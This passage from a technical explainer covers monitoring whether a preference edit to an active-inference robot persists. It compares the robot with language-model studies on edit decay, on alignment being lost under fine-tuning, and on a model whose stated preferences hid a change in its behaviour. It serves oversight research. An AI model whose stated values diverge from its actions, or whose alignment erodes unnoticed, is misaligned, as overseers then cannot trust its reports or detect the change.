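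A short test is misleading when the starting counts are large. After 500 readings, the preference for X is about 0.34 if the robot started with counts of 10 and 90, but only 0.11 if it started with 1,000 and 9,000. An operator who stopped there would conclude that the second edit had held, although the preference is drifting in the same way, 100 times more slowly. It would take 8,000 readings to reach 0.20, or 80 days at 100 readings a day.

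The share of X among the readings gives an earlier warning. About 31 of the first 100 readings would be X, but a preference of 0.1 stays steady only if about 10 are. The excess is far too large to be chance, and it is equally visible whether the counts are large or small. The operator can put the observed share into the drift formula to estimate when the preference will reach the threshold. This estimate will be too early or too late if those 100 readings were unusual, so monitoring should cover at least one full cycle of the building's routine, including weekends and regular maintenance.

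After that, the operator can space the checks in proportion to the total count. If the program checks C each time the total has grown by 10%, a preference of 0.10 can't pass 0.20 between two checks, even if every reading is X. The first of these checks comes after 10 readings with the smaller counts and after 1,000 with the larger ones.

Multiplying a copy's learning rate for C by 100 also makes the test faster. Counts of 1,000 and 9,000 then drift as quickly as counts of 10 and 90 normally would, so 80 readings can replace 8,000. The result is noisier, but averaging 20 copies would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.005. This doesn't speed up changes in A, B or habits, and it gives the wrong answer if the program forgets old counts.

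### Comparing copies to find the cause

If the robot starts going left again, the operator can make eight versions of the copy saved just after the edit. These cover every combination of three settings:

- C learning is on or off.
- A and B learning are on or off.
- Habits are kept and still learning, or reset to equal counts and frozen.

Sajid and colleagues switched likelihood and preference learning on separately in a similar way, but in agents that nobody had edited.

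A ninth agent should start with the edited preferences and none of the robot's history. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular content from a trained model, uses a comparable control, a model retrained without that content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how an unlearned model can recover the removed content after further training on harmless data. Ideally, the retrained model would not recover it. If the agent with no history goes left as often as the edited robot, the old experience isn't needed to explain the behaviour.

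The copies should first learn from a recording of the working robot's actions and readings. Because they all receive the same evidence, any differences come from what each copy can learn. They should then run freely, because a recording can't reproduce the feedback between a copy's choices and its later readings. Each copy should do this several times with different random seeds. After each run, the operator tests the copies on the fixed tasks with learning off.

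| Where the old behaviour returns | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Only in copies that learn C, and C has moved | Drift in the preferences | Protect C |
| In copies that learn A and B, even with C frozen | The world model | Repeat with A and B learning separately |
| In copies with the old habits, from the first trip | Habit | Reset the habit counts |
| Only in copies that learn C as well as A and B | The world model sends the robot left, and C then learns from the trips | Correct the world model, then restore C |
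| In every copy and the agent with no history | The surroundings, or a goal that is out of reach | Inspect the route and the stations |
| In the working robot but in none of the copies | A restart, an old backup or another overwrite | Compare the stored files |

Running all eight copies, instead of changing one setting at a time, makes it possible to detect the combined cause in the fourth row. Suppose a blocked passage teaches the robot that "go right" fails. It then makes more trips left, and each one adds to its preference for X. If C were frozen, the robot could return to the station on the right after learning that the passage was clear. If B were frozen, it would not have made the extra trips. Learning in B or C alone would therefore not restore the old behaviour.

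The copy with all learning off and its habits reset is a check on the test itself. Its plan probabilities on the fixed tasks should never change. If they do, something else is changing, such as the precision.

### Signals that mislead

**Exploration can look like a return to the old goal.** At a precision of 1, an information bonus of 1 nat for going left raises the share of trips that go left from 10% to 23%, even though the preference for X is still 0.1. Printing the preference and information terms of G separately shows which one favours the trip. The bonus disappears once the robot has explored enough, but drift in C need not stop then.

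The surroundings may have changed instead of the agent. To check, the operator can load the copy saved just after the edit and run it in the building as it is now. If the copy goes left as often as the working robot, later learning isn't the cause. If only the working robot goes left, something in its memory has changed since the edit.

The old behaviour can return while C remains exactly as edited, so a monitor that reads only C will report success. The fixed tasks will reveal a return caused by a habit or a mistaken belief about a route. If the preferences are over hidden states, the program should also log the outcomes that C implies under the current A.

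### What comparable tests found in neural networks

Researchers have run before-and-after tests on language models, which store what they learn in billions of shared weights. The nearest equivalent of a runtime edit is knowledge editing, which changes some of those weights to alter a particular answer. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, stands in for later experience.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) compared untouched models with models they had fine-tuned, edited, or edited and then fine-tuned. Across 254 configurations, edits generally decayed, but by very different amounts. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with the AlphaEdit method, a light form of fine-tuning cut the success rate from 93% to 50%. After 1,000 edits to GPT-J with another method, MEMIT, full fine-tuning cut it only from 99.1% to 98.7%. Some edits that had failed at first began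 to work after fine-tuning, so the researchers recommend tracking each edit as well as the average.

A high probability immediately after an edit doesn't show that the edit will last. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and compared them with 100 facts the model had learned in its original training. They removed related text from the fine-tuning data so that it wouldn't contradict the edits. After fine-tuning, the model retained about 80% of the original facts but generally a smaller share of the edits. One edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The model gave "Apple" a probability of 0.99 after the edit, but this fell to 0.30 before the model was halfway through its first pass over the fine-tuning data. After two passes, its top answers were Intel, Nokia and Google.

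The original answer, Microsoft, did not return. Cheng and colleagues also found that another answer of the same kind often replaced a lost edit. An operator who tested only for the old outcome would miss this failure, which is a good reason to measure distance from the edit as well.

The two studies had different results from freezing the edited layers. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, edits made in an early layer lasted as well as the original facts. Cheng and colleagues tested 1,000 edits in Llama 2. About 91% worked after they fine-tuned every layer, but only 60% did when they left the edited layers frozen. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each, which disrupts edits that depend on several layers working together. Freezing the edited layers therefore doesn't reliably protect edits in these models.

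In *ForgetBench*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well edits survive later ones by making up to 500 in sequence and retesting all the earlier ones after every ten. They define an edit's half-life as the number of later edits before average recall falls to half its initial level. For isolated facts, half-lives ranged from 5 to more than 500, the longest the test could measure. The method with the shortest half-life produced edits that worked only 20% of the time to begin with. For the longest-lasting edits, accuracy fell by 93 percentage points when the researchers reworded the questions. Fixed tasks for an edited agent should therefore include variations on the situation in which the operator first checked the edit.

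Tests of alignment training, which aims to make models behave as people intend, measure more directly whether old behaviour returns. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desired text and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the desired text started with better scores but lost them faster. The decline slowed as the models approached their earlier behaviour.

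Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, added a third stage: they trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it, and then repeated the original training. The reversal was rapid however long the first stage had lasted. They then compared models whose scores had returned to about the same starting level, and those with a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster. The models had kept a trace of the earlier training that their scores didn't show, so Huang and colleagues advise against judging alignment by behaviour alone. In the robot, an operator can look for such traces directly in the counts.

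Harmless data can also push a model back. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an aligned Qwen model on 3,000 ordinary instructions, then measured its KL divergence from the unaligned and aligned models, as in the table of distances above. When they used the examples with the largest gradients, the model ended up 0.14 from the unaligned model and 0.25 from the aligned one, and the success rate of attacks on its safeguards rose from 2.1% to 18.4%. With moderate-gradient examples, the distances were 0.18 and 0.17, and 5.8% of attacks succeeded.

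Some effects of early training last through later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and added documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the data. This cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After identical further training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them. The further training also promoted safety, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect would survive training that promoted unsafe behaviour.

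Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) applied opposing pressure in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules. They fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples where following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, however, the model still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. Asking the model about its preferences would therefore not have revealed the change, just as reading C can fail to reveal a change in the robot's behaviour.

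### Where the comparison breaks down

None of these figures give a drift rate for the robot. A language model uses the same weights for many purposes, so training on unrelated text can damage an edit. The robot's preference counts are separate, so a battery reading can't change the balance between X and Y. Its preference also moves towards a value the operator can calculate from the readings, while a network that loses an edit may end up with an answer nobody intended.

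Many of the robot's new readings also result from its own choices, whereas researchers chose the training data in the language model experiments. And changing a fact, such as the developer of a phone system, doesn't give a model a new goal, so the decay of factual edits is weak evidence about whether an old goal would return.

The comparison is closer for active inference agents that store their preferences in a neural network, such as those Shin and colleagues trained on expert demonstrations. An operator can't read the confidence behind such a preference from a count or use the drift formula to predict how the preference will change. The main way to find out whether an edit had held would be to test the agent on the same tasks before and after further training.
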